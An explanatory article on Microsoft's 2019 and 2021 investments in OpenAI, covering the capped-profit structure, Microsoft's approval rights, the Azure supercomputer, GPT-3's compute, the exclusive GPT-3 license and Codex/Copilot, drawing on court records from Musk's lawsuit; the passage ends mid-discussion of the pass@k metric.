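# Microsoft's 2021 investment in OpenAI and the exclusive GPT-3 license

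## The 2019 agreement, the Azure supercomputer and GPT-3

In March 2021 Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory controlled by a nonprofit, and neither company announced it. The investment made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft for both money and computing. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw, lays out the investment's main terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued the order in January 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

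The 2021 deal built on one from July 2019, which is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual structure. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can, and they wanted the public to benefit from it. By 2017 the founders had come to doubt that donations could ever pay for the work. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company of its own.

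### OpenAI LP and the capped profit

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. OpenAI's nonprofit ran the business as the general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners who contributed money or work in return for a share of the profits. When it announced the company, OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" hybrid. Each limited partner negotiated a maximum return in advance, and any earnings beyond those maximums belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower cap.

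In the same post, OpenAI promised to put its mission ahead of its investors' interests. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

OpenAI did not publish the total of the caps. A company representative later testified that it was "north of $250 billion", according to the order on FindLaw, and that investors and employees had to receive that sum before the nonprofit shared in what remained. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed as a nonprofit into the for-profit side, though the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI argued that AGI would be worth orders of magnitude more than the caps.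 In that case the nonprofit would get most of the value, but its share of the profits might be nothing if OpenAI became only a very successful software company.

### Why Microsoft wanted the deal

Microsoft had not always been keen. It gave OpenAI discounted computing from 2016, but in 2017 its cloud executives balked at the cost of a much larger request, for a project to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI took the work to Google. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", as GeekWire found in a review of more than 200 court documents. (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training AI models.)

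By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind because of Google's work on language models. In a partly redacted email of June 12 to chief executive Satya Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he admitted that he had been dismissive of the big laboratories while they competed at games. They then applied the same infrastructure to language. Microsoft had needed about six months to copy BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), even with the design in hand, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had meanwhile gained a year in which to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

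Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the investment. The email became public through the federal antitrust case against Google. Fortune (2024) treated it as an early recognition of how much infrastructure modern AI would need.

Scott and Hood made the formal case to Microsoft's board in a separate, confidential memo in June 2019, asking the directors to approve $1 billion, according to GeekWire's coverage of Scott's testimony at the 2026 trial. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead, that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results, and that building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, meaning a customer that would strain the system enough to show Microsoft what it had to build. Google had such a customer in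 its own research teams.

Executives who wanted the deal wrote both documents to argue for it, and the memo in particular was meant to persuade a board. But the admission that Microsoft spent six months on BERT is specific and unflattering, so it is hard to dismiss as salesmanship. Not everyone at Microsoft drew Scott's conclusion from that experience. Nadella testified that Gates wanted the company to "just do our own".

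### The terms of July 2019

The two companies announced the deal on July 22, 2019. Their joint press release put Microsoft's investment at $1 billion and listed three commitments (Microsoft, 2019). The companies would build supercomputing technology together, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technology. OpenAI (2019) added in a post that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman wrote there that building a product was the obvious way to cover the cost of computing but would change OpenAI's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead.

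According to the court, Microsoft paid $1 billion for a convertible limited partnership interest, a holding that could later turn into another kind of stake. The investment had a return cap of $20 billion, or 20 times the money Microsoft put in, compared with 100 times for OpenAI's first investors. Microsoft also signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement (the collaboration agreement) with both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP. Under the agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and would be the only supplier of cloud computing to either entity. The agreement also gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one model for one year. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had an option to invest another $1 billion.

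No figures beyond the first billion became public at the time. OpenAI declined to disclose the return cap when Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* asked about it that week (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

Eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote to Nadella, Scott and other executives that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The email as GeekWire quoted it does not make clear which cap she meant. Only a few dozen companies in the world were worth $250 billion in 2019, so she probably meant Microsoft's own $20 billion cap. She expected Microsoft to gain more from Azure sales, which the cap did not cover. If OpenAI succeeded, it would buy enormous amounts of computing from Azure, and Microsoft would book that as ordinary revenue. Kahn, from outside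 the company, had also observed that part of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases.

### The approval right over "Major Decisions"

Microsoft also gained voting power that neither company mentioned in its announcement. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, described a category of "Major Decisions". It covered merging, dissolving or restructuring the company and paying money out to its partners. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, and the partnership agreement weighted each partner's vote by the capital it had contributed.

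Microsoft had contributed about 85 percent of the investors' money. The other 15 percent was not enough for a majority, so no major decision could pass without Microsoft's approval. If Microsoft's share includes its full $1 billion, the other investors had put in about $176 million in total.

This can be true even though Brockman told Kahn in July 2019 that Microsoft "owns a significant but not majority" stake. A stake in the profits differs from a share of the contributed capital. Employees held interests in the partnership for which they had presumably paid no cash, and the nonprofit had its own claim. Microsoft could therefore have owned less than half of the partnership while holding 85 percent of the votes that counted for this purpose.

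At the trial, the parties disputed how much power the right gave Microsoft. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, acknowledged that the company had supplied 98 percent of the for-profit's capital "at one point in time" and held effective approval rights over major transactions, GeekWire reported. Musk's lawyers called that control. Wetter replied that Microsoft had never rejected a request. Microsoft also had no seat on the nonprofit's board, although Brockman had told Kahn that it was entitled to one.

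Microsoft's veto gave it less power than control would have, since Microsoft could not use it to make OpenAI adopt a plan. Even when the veto went unused, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to restructure the company had to start from what Microsoft would accept. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's public description of itself as a company controlled by its nonprofit's board.

### The supercomputer

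Microsoft presented the promised supercomputer in May 2020 at Build, its conference for software developers. Microsoft had built the system "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". According to the announcement, it had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 processor cores and a network link of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server, which normally houses several GPUs.

Microsoft also claimed that the machine was among the world's top five publicly disclosed supercomputers, based on its own comparison with the TOP500, a list that ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on a standard benchmark. The announcement includes no benchmark score, so the hardware figures are better evidence of the machine's size than the ranking.

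Without a fast network, ten thousand GPUs would be of little use for training one large model, because the model does not fit on any one of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI published that same month, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, while the V100, the Nvidia GPU on which OpenAI trained it, had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore place different layers, or different parts of one layer, on different GPUs. This is called model parallelism, and it requires each GPU to receive results from other GPUs before it can continue. To speed up training, engineers also run several copies of the model, feed each a different batch of text, and periodically average what the copies have learned. This is called data parallelism, and it also requires the copies to exchange very large amounts of data.

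A network link of 400 gigabits per second can move 350 gigabytes in seven seconds, while a link of one gigabit per second would take about 47 minutes. GPT-3's training involved more than 90,000 successive updates to its parameters. Real systems spread the traffic over many links and overlap it with computation, so these times are illustrative, but on slow links the GPUs would be idle nearly all the time. Scott's 2019 complaint about BERT concerned infrastructure in this sense, which includes networks and software as well as chips.

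### GPT-3 and the computing behind it

GPT-3 is a language model trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it was ten times larger than any earlier language model, excluding "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Until then, developers usually took a general model and retrained it for each task on thousands of labeled examples. The OpenAI team built a much larger model to test whether it could pick up a task from the prompt alone, the text a user types in. For example, a user might write an instruction, a few English sentences with their French translations, and one more English sentence, and the model would continue with the French without any change to its parameters.

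This approach often worked. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with several. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 percent with examples in the prompt. The previous best was 68.0 percent, set by Microsoft's own 17-billion-parameter Turing model. Other results were weaker. On Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent, while a much smaller model trained for such questions scored 36.6 percent.

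Larger models learned better from examples in the prompt. On the LAMBADA benchmark, adding examples lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20 percent but raised the full GPT-3's by 10 percent. This finding was the most relevant to the partnership because it gave OpenAI a strong reason to want bigger models and therefore bigger computers.

Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained all the models on V100 GPUs in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", but they did not name the cluster. It was probably the first supercomputer Microsoft and OpenAI built together. According to GeekWire's trial report, the companies completed that machine within six months of the 2019 deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. By that account, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on the machine before Microsoft unveiled it.

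How large a job was it? The paper's own count of the arithmetic is easy to follow. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. The team trained the model on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

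To turn this into time requires a speed, which the paper does not give. Suppose each V100 sustained 30 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of its advertised peak; this is an assumption, though a realistic one for training at that scale. Then:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹³ per second) ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds ≈ 330 GPU-years

Training GPT-3 would have taken about 330 years on one GPU, or 12 days on 10,000 GPUs with the work divided perfectly. The 12-day estimate rises to 18 days if each GPU performed 20 trillion operations per second, and falls to 9 days at 40 trillion. These full-cluster estimates are shorter than the actual training time because OpenAI had only part of the cluster. With a quarter of the GPUs, the run would have taken about 48 days.

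OpenAI tried to remove from GPT-3's training data any text that overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it, but later found that a bug had let some through. Training the model again would have cost too much, even with Microsoft's supercomputer, so the team measured how the overlap affected the test results and left the model as it was.

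## The exclusive GPT-3 license of September 2020

On June 11, 2020, within weeks of publishing GPT-3, OpenAI began selling access to it through the OpenAI API, its first commercial product. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. A developer's software sends text to the computers that run GPT-3 and receives the model's continuation, so the customer never holds a copy of the model.

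Customers could steer GPT-3 by putting a few examples in the prompt, as the researchers had done in their tests, or by training it further on their own data. OpenAI started with a private beta, a trial open only to approved users. Early users included the search company Algolia, Reddit and the study-aid maker Quizlet. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to join.

### Why OpenAI kept the model to itself

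AI researchers often publish their trained models so that anyone can download, run and alter them. OpenAI had held back GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in 2019, partly because it feared that people would use the model for disinformation. In the API's launch post, updated in September 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its new models instead of releasing them. Income from customers would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few besides large companies could afford to run the models themselves, so an API would make them available to smaller organizations. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

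To enforce this, OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use it and how risky and "open-ended" it was. OpenAI worried more about products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt than about those that kept to a few topics or had a person check the output.

The cost argument is a good reason to offer an API, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-3. Just loading the model would take eleven of the V100 GPUs on which OpenAI trained it, so a small company in 2020 was much better off paying for each request. But OpenAI could have offered an API while also releasing the model to universities and companies that had the hardware. Only the need for income and the fear of misuse explain why it didn't.

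Some evidence supported the fear of misuse. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft gets exclusive license for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model*, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, whom OpenAI had given access to GPT-3, found that it could produce text persuasive enough for extremists to use to radicalize people.

### The announcement

On September 22, 2020, Microsoft and OpenAI published separate posts that described their GPT-3 license differently. In Microsoft's post, Kevin Scott announced that the company would "exclusively license GPT-3" and use it to build products for its customers. He mentioned help with writing, summaries of long documents or code, and translation as possible uses, but named no product. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and did not use the word "exclusive".

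Both companies promised that the API would continue. Neither disclosed a price, and neither mentioned a time limit.

Scott also wrote in the announcement that Microsoft wanted its AI platform to be "available to everyone". Although the license was exclusive, outsiders could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which ran on Azure. Microsoft therefore supplied the computing whether a customer bought GPT-3's output from OpenAI or used it inside a Microsoft product.

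### What "exclusive" meant

Anyone OpenAI approved could still use GPT-3, but a Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that week that the license gave the company unique access to the model's underlying code, which contained technical advances it hoped to build into its products (Nick Statt, *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI's groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model*). Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft* quoted OpenAI spokesperson Kelly Sims as saying that "nothing changes" for current or future users of the API, and added that Microsoft could offer GPT-3 to its own customers.

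"Code" is a loose word here. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in its paper, but nobody outside the company could cheaply reproduce the trained parameters. The spokesperson did not mention them. However, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) reported that Microsoft could embed, repurpose and modify the model as it pleased, and Microsoft would have needed the parameters to do that.

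In late 2020, a small company that wanted to use GPT-3 to add a writing assistant to a word processor would have had to apply for access, pass OpenAI's review and send its users' text to OpenAI. It could adapt the model with its own data, but only through OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI could end its access. Microsoft, building the same feature, could run the model itself, examine its inner workings, modify it and combine it with other software. A rival such as Google or Amazon could at best become an API customer.

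OpenAI kept the right to sell GPT-3, although in strict legal usage an exclusive license often bars even the owner from using the technology. Nadella testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had let OpenAI keep the right to commercialize its own technology despite the exclusive license, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He was describing the partnership as a whole, but his account matches what both companies announced about GPT-3.

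Microsoft later sold access to GPT-3 as well, through its Azure OpenAI Service. When Microsoft introduced the service, an executive said the company was taking what OpenAI had released and adding the "enterprise promises" businesses needed, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*. By then Microsoft also held the wider rights it gained in March 2021, so the service is weak evidence of what the 2020 license allowed on its own. Exclusivity in some form lasted until April 2026, when the companies agreed to end Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

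### The one-model clause of 2019

OpenAI had already agreed to give Microsoft an exclusive license to one model in July 2019, fourteen months before the GPT-3 announcement. According to the court order on FindLaw, their collaboration agreement made the license exclusive for one year and barred OpenAI from making the model open source during that time. Readers of the two posts knew from the companies' earlier announcement that the 2019 partnership involved licensing, but they did not know about the exclusivity, so they could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had only just decided to grant Microsoft an exclusive license.

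GPT-3 was probably that model. The clause and the announcement both concern an exclusive license to a single model, and OpenAI described the GPT-3 license "as part of a multiyear partnership" announced the year before. This would also explain the missing price, since Microsoft would already have paid for the license through the 2019 deal. At trial, Nadella described three transactions with OpenAI, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, each of which combined an investment with rights to technology. That list doesn't include a separate purchase in 2020.

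Some details fit less well with the idea that the GPT-3 license came from the 2019 right. OpenAI wrote that it "has agreed" to license GPT-3, which sounds like a new agreement, although the companies may have needed a further contract to put the 2019 right into effect. Neither company mentioned a one-year limit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the clause and the GPT-3 license in consecutive paragraphs of her order, but she did not connect them or name the model that the clause covered. The text of the collaboration agreement, or a notice in which Microsoft chose its model, would show whether they are linked, but neither is public, so the link remains an inference.

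If the inference is right, OpenAI's three reasons for not releasing GPT-3 were incomplete by September 2020, because a contract also barred it from open-sourcing the model for a year. Whether OpenAI was already bound by this when it launched the API in June depends on when the two companies settled on GPT-3, which the order does not establish. OpenAI's stated reasons could still have been sincere, since it could have wanted to keep GPT-3 closed for safety and also sold a promise to do so. But after the sale it was no longer free to change its mind, and the public, which was then debating whether OpenAI should release the model, had no way of knowing that.

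The one-year limit may never have mattered. If the year began with the announcement, it would have ended in September 2021, six months after the companies widened Microsoft's rights.

### "The opposite of open"

MIT Technology Review published the most developed criticism on September 23. It wrote in the subheading that OpenAI "was supposed to benefit humanity" and was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". It argued that advanced AI needed so much computing power that only the wealthiest companies could pay for it, which gave them outsize influence over both the research and the finished systems. In the magazine's view, OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative that relied on neither corporate nor government money, and the license suggested that it no longer did. The magazine expected GPT-3 to be only the first model that OpenAI would license exclusively to Microsoft.

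The criticism was fair, but OpenAI had given up that independence a year earlier, when it accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion. MIT Technology Review described that investment as a mix of cash and Azure credits. The license was a more visible consequence of OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

Experts GeekWire consulted that week disagreed about the deal. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, proposed renaming the company "ClosedAI" and called it for-profit "for all intents and purposes". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had become more commercial because it had to compete with corporate labs. He also thought Microsoft was better equipped to handle licensing. Greg Gottesman, whose startup studio was building several prototypes on GPT-3, hoped that "the platform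 will remain open". Companies like his had the most immediate stake in whether it did, because their products depended on access that OpenAI could withdraw.

Musk also criticized the license. He had kept paying for OpenAI's office space after leaving its board, and he made his last payment on September 14, 2020, eight days before the announcement. In response to a report about the license, he posted, "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Nadella testified in 2026 that Musk had never contacted him to object to the license, GeekWire reported. Jay Jurata, one of Microsoft's lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that they used the post against Musk at trial.

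Musk's first sentence, about openness, is hard to dispute, at least if "open" means that anyone may inspect and use the model. His second, that OpenAI was "captured", is a claim about who controlled the company. The license is poor evidence for that, since a company can license its best product to one partner and still run its own affairs. Microsoft's undisclosed right to approve OpenAI's major decisions would have been better evidence.

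OpenAI defended the license as it had defended the API, arguing that controlled, paid access was safer than open release and would fund its work. It held this position for years, and in a later comment to a US government agency on open model weights (a model's trained parameters), it quoted its 2020 statements about funding and misuse to explain how it had released GPT-3.

The safety argument can justify giving the model itself to very few companies, but not limiting it by contract to one chosen in advance. Microsoft could protect the model from theft and had a reputation to lose if customers misused it. Another large firm with equally good safeguards would have posed no greater danger and would have brought in more money. Exclusivity benefited Microsoft by keeping the model from its competitors, and OpenAI could offer it in return for the capital and computing it needed. OpenAI's case for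 exclusivity therefore rests on the claim that it could not have paid for its research otherwise. Domingos accepted that claim, but anyone who rejects it has little reason to accept the exclusive license, even if GPT-3 might have been dangerous in the wrong hands.

### The October 2020 meeting notes

Musk's view of the partnership came up within weeks, at a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020. Notes from the meeting became an exhibit in his lawsuit, and the order on FindLaw quotes a few fragments of them. The executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (the quotation ends there). Nadella commented that Microsoft needed to "think … through" Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

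Gonzalez Rogers completed the phrase with "OpenAI", putting "presumably" before it to mark it as her own reading. She is probably right, because the same notes mention OpenAI by name. But the license was a month old, and the speaker could have meant that Microsoft effectively owned GPT-3 or the technology behind it.

Even with "OpenAI" filled in, the remark could be an admission that Microsoft had practical control or a worry that outsiders would think so. GeekWire took it as a worry and wrote that the executives had discussed the "perception" of ownership, but the judge's account does not use the word "perception." Nadella's interest in Musk's perspective fits GeekWire's reading slightly better, but the fragments are too short to tell which reading is right.

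In January 2026, the judge cited the notes as part of the evidence for sending to trial Musk's claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to him. At that stage, a judge must read the evidence in the way most favorable to the side that wants a trial, here Musk. She concluded that a jury could infer from the notes and other documents that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach. She did not need to decide whether Microsoft owned OpenAI, in effect or otherwise, and made no finding that it did.

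## The second investment of March 2021 and GitHub Copilot

By early 2021 OpenAI wanted more money from Microsoft, and Altman was willing to make concessions to get it. The companies already had a term sheet, a short outline of the deal's main terms that precedes the contracts. In February Altman emailed Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", according to court exhibits reported by GeekWire. He wanted Microsoft to earn "a bunch of money" quickly and hoped its executives would be keen to invest again soon.

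The email shows who was asking, but not how much Altman changed his position, because GeekWire quoted neither the term sheet nor Microsoft's reply. Musk's side also chose these exhibits to support his case, so they probably omit much of the bargaining.

### What the companies agreed

The deal closed in March. According to the order in *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft invested $2 billion in OpenAI LP, with its return capped at $12 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI LP and the nonprofit also amended their collaboration agreement so that Microsoft would build more supercomputing capacity and gain wider rights to commercialize the resulting technology. Both OpenAI entities promised, as they had in 2019, that they had the power to sign and that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else. Microsoft later relied on such assurances in its defense against Musk.

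Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI when it investigated whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that the 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercializing new technology from the partnership. The 2021 agreements replaced them and allowed OpenAI to commercialize as well, but the CMA redacted exactly what OpenAI could commercialize.

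This is odd because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020. Perhaps Microsoft had consented separately, and the 2021 contract only formalized what OpenAI was already doing. Or the 2019 restriction may have been narrower than the CMA's one-sentence summary of it. Either way, the amendment gave rights to both companies.

### How much Microsoft paid, and in what form

GeekWire described the investment as "up to" $2 billion, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Microsoft invested $2 billion. Both descriptions can be correct if $2 billion was a commitment that Microsoft paid in stages. In a 2024 securities filing, Microsoft reported "total funding commitments of $13 billion" to OpenAI. Subtracting the $1 billion from 2019 and the $10 billion from 2023 leaves $2 billion for 2021, so there is little doubt about the 2021 amount, though the payment dates are unknown.

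It is also unknown how much of the money was cash. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns FTC Says* (2025) reported that much of Microsoft's funding came as Azure credits, but did not break this down by year. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and two similar ones. FTC staff found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff called this "circular spending" and warned that not every term they described applied to every partnership.

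Azure credits and cash that OpenAI had to spend on Azure would have been worth about the same to OpenAI, since both paid for computing. Both cost Microsoft less than the stated amount, because cash spent on Azure came back as revenue and a dollar of credit cost only what Microsoft spent to provide the computing.

Microsoft also held an option from 2019 to invest a second billion dollars. It is unknown whether the 2021 deal used this option. If the option had carried the same terms as the first billion, returns on the second billion alone would have been capped at $20 billion, but the cap on the whole 2021 investment was $12 billion. So either the option had less generous terms from the start, or the companies set it aside and negotiated a new deal. The negotiable term sheet suggests a new deal, since a party exercising an option normally accepts the terms already agreed.

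### The $92 billion ceiling

Microsoft's return cap was 20 times its money in 2019 and 6 times its money in both later rounds:

| Investment | Amount | Return cap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected to offer later investors lower caps. By 2021 it had good reason to insist on one, because GPT-3 worked and had paying customers, so Microsoft was taking less risk. The lower cap did not necessarily make the deal worse for Microsoft overall, because the company also received wider commercial rights, and the cap did not limit what it could earn from Azure or its own products.

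The total matches a figure that came up at the 2026 trial. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo that put the return on the $13 billion at $92 billion. Because this is exactly the sum of the three caps, it is better understood as the most Microsoft could collect under the terms at that time than as the return it expected. GeekWire called the figure a projection, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target, probably because of its name in the contract. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that name as the "target redemption amount". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella answered that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative".

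The ceiling was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Molo told the court that this would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years, and four increases do multiply a sum by 2.07, which would give about $191 billion. However, Gonzalez Rogers described the increase as part of the 2023 investment's terms and attached it to the $60 billion cap. If the older caps stayed fixed, four increases would have raised the total to about $156 billion:

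$20 billion + $12 billion + ($60 billion × 1.2⁴) ≈ $156 billion

On that reading, the 2021 investment would have stayed capped at $12 billion no matter how long Microsoft waited. The companies never had to resolve the difference because they abolished the caps in their 2025 restructuring.

David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, compared Microsoft's target amount with everyone else's. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay all the targets, and Microsoft's $92 billion was a third of that. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2 percent. That target was 100 times the $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. OpenAI's first investors received the same multiple, so the nonprofit's share was small because of the low valuation, not a low multiple. Schizer's percentage leaves out the nonprofit's right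 to whatever remained after the $275 billion, though he noted that annual increases in the targets would reduce that remainder.

### Microsoft's share of the capital

The 2021 money also affected Microsoft's approval right over OpenAI's major decisions, because it probably raised Microsoft's share of the contributed capital, which had been about 85 percent. Suppose the other partners added nothing to their roughly $176 million and Microsoft paid the full $2 billion. Its share would then have been:

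$3 billion ÷ $3.176 billion ≈ 94 percent

GeekWire gave no date for the 98 percent share that Wetter acknowledged at trial, but Microsoft is unlikely to have reached it in 2021. With $3 billion from Microsoft, a 98 percent share would mean that everyone else had contributed only about $61 million, about a third of the $176 million implied by the 85 percent figure. If other contributions had stayed at $176 million, Microsoft would have needed to contribute about $8.6 billion to reach 98 percent, and it did not commit that much until January 2023.

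The March 2021 investment made Microsoft's approval right harder to remove but no stronger, since the right required only a majority and Microsoft's share rose from 85 to 94 percent. Before the investment, new investors could have reduced Microsoft to half of the capital by contributing about $824 million, so on paper OpenAI could have escaped the veto in 2020 with one large funding round from someone else. Afterward, new investors would have needed to contribute about $2.8 billion, more than three times as much.

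This assumes that the voting rule stayed the same. The evidence for the rule is an OpenAI memo from June 2019, before the companies rewrote the partnership agreement in 2021. Some of Microsoft's other rights did carry over. The CMA found that Microsoft could appoint a director of the nonprofit under both the 2019 and 2021 agreements but never did, and that the 2023 agreements dropped the right.

The CMA distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy, which a veto can provide, from "de facto control", which requires the ability to determine that policy. Microsoft acknowledged to the regulator that it had been able to exert material influence since 2019. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that this influence was high but did not amount to control. It was assessing the partnership as it stood then, after OpenAI had gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, so its conclusion doesn't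 settle how much power Microsoft had in 2021.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Neither the court's summary nor the CMA's mentions any safety terms in the 2021 agreements. The CMA removed a lot of text at the companies' request, so its silence is not strong evidence that there were none.

Microsoft wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that it and OpenAI had established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board "in 2021" to review powerful models before release. It gave no month and did not mention the investment, so it is unclear whether the board came out of the March contract.

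OpenAI (2023) wrote in its statement for the summit that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level. The board had no say over whether to train them. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was "the first eligible deployment". So the process, which dated from 2021, did not cover any release that year or the next, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, the partnership's best-known product at the time.

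### Codex and GitHub Copilot

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft has owned it since 2018. On June 29, 2021, three months after the investment, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI GPT model further trained on code.

Copilot works by predicting the next word, as GPT-3 does. It sends the model the text around the programmer's cursor, including comments, function names and earlier lines. Suppose a programmer writes the comment "return the average of a list of numbers" and then the first line of a function called `average`. The model was trained on many similar functions and will probably continue with `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`. Copilot shows this suggestion in gray, and the programmer can accept it with one key. The first version of Copilot did not run the code to check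 whether it worked. The suggestion above, for example, crashes if the list is empty because it divides by zero.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), describes the model. OpenAI started with GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them on Azure, using 159 gigabytes of Python code collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories (folders of project files). Copilot used a separate version, which the paper does not evaluate.

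To measure how well Codex could program, the researchers wrote a set of 164 problems called HumanEval. They wrote the problems by hand because the model might already have seen published ones and their solutions on GitHub. Each problem gave the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, sometimes with examples. The model wrote the rest, and its answer counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, of which there were about eight on average. Earlier researchers had often scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference answer, which is a poor measure because code can closely resemble a working program and still fail.

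With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, an openly available model whose training text included some code, solved 11.4 percent. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct solution for 70.2 percent of the problems.

The gap between 28.8 and 70.2 percent comes from problems that Codex solved only occasionally. To estimate the chance of success in *k* attempts, the researchers generated *n* answers to a problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of *k* answers would include at least one of them:

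pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

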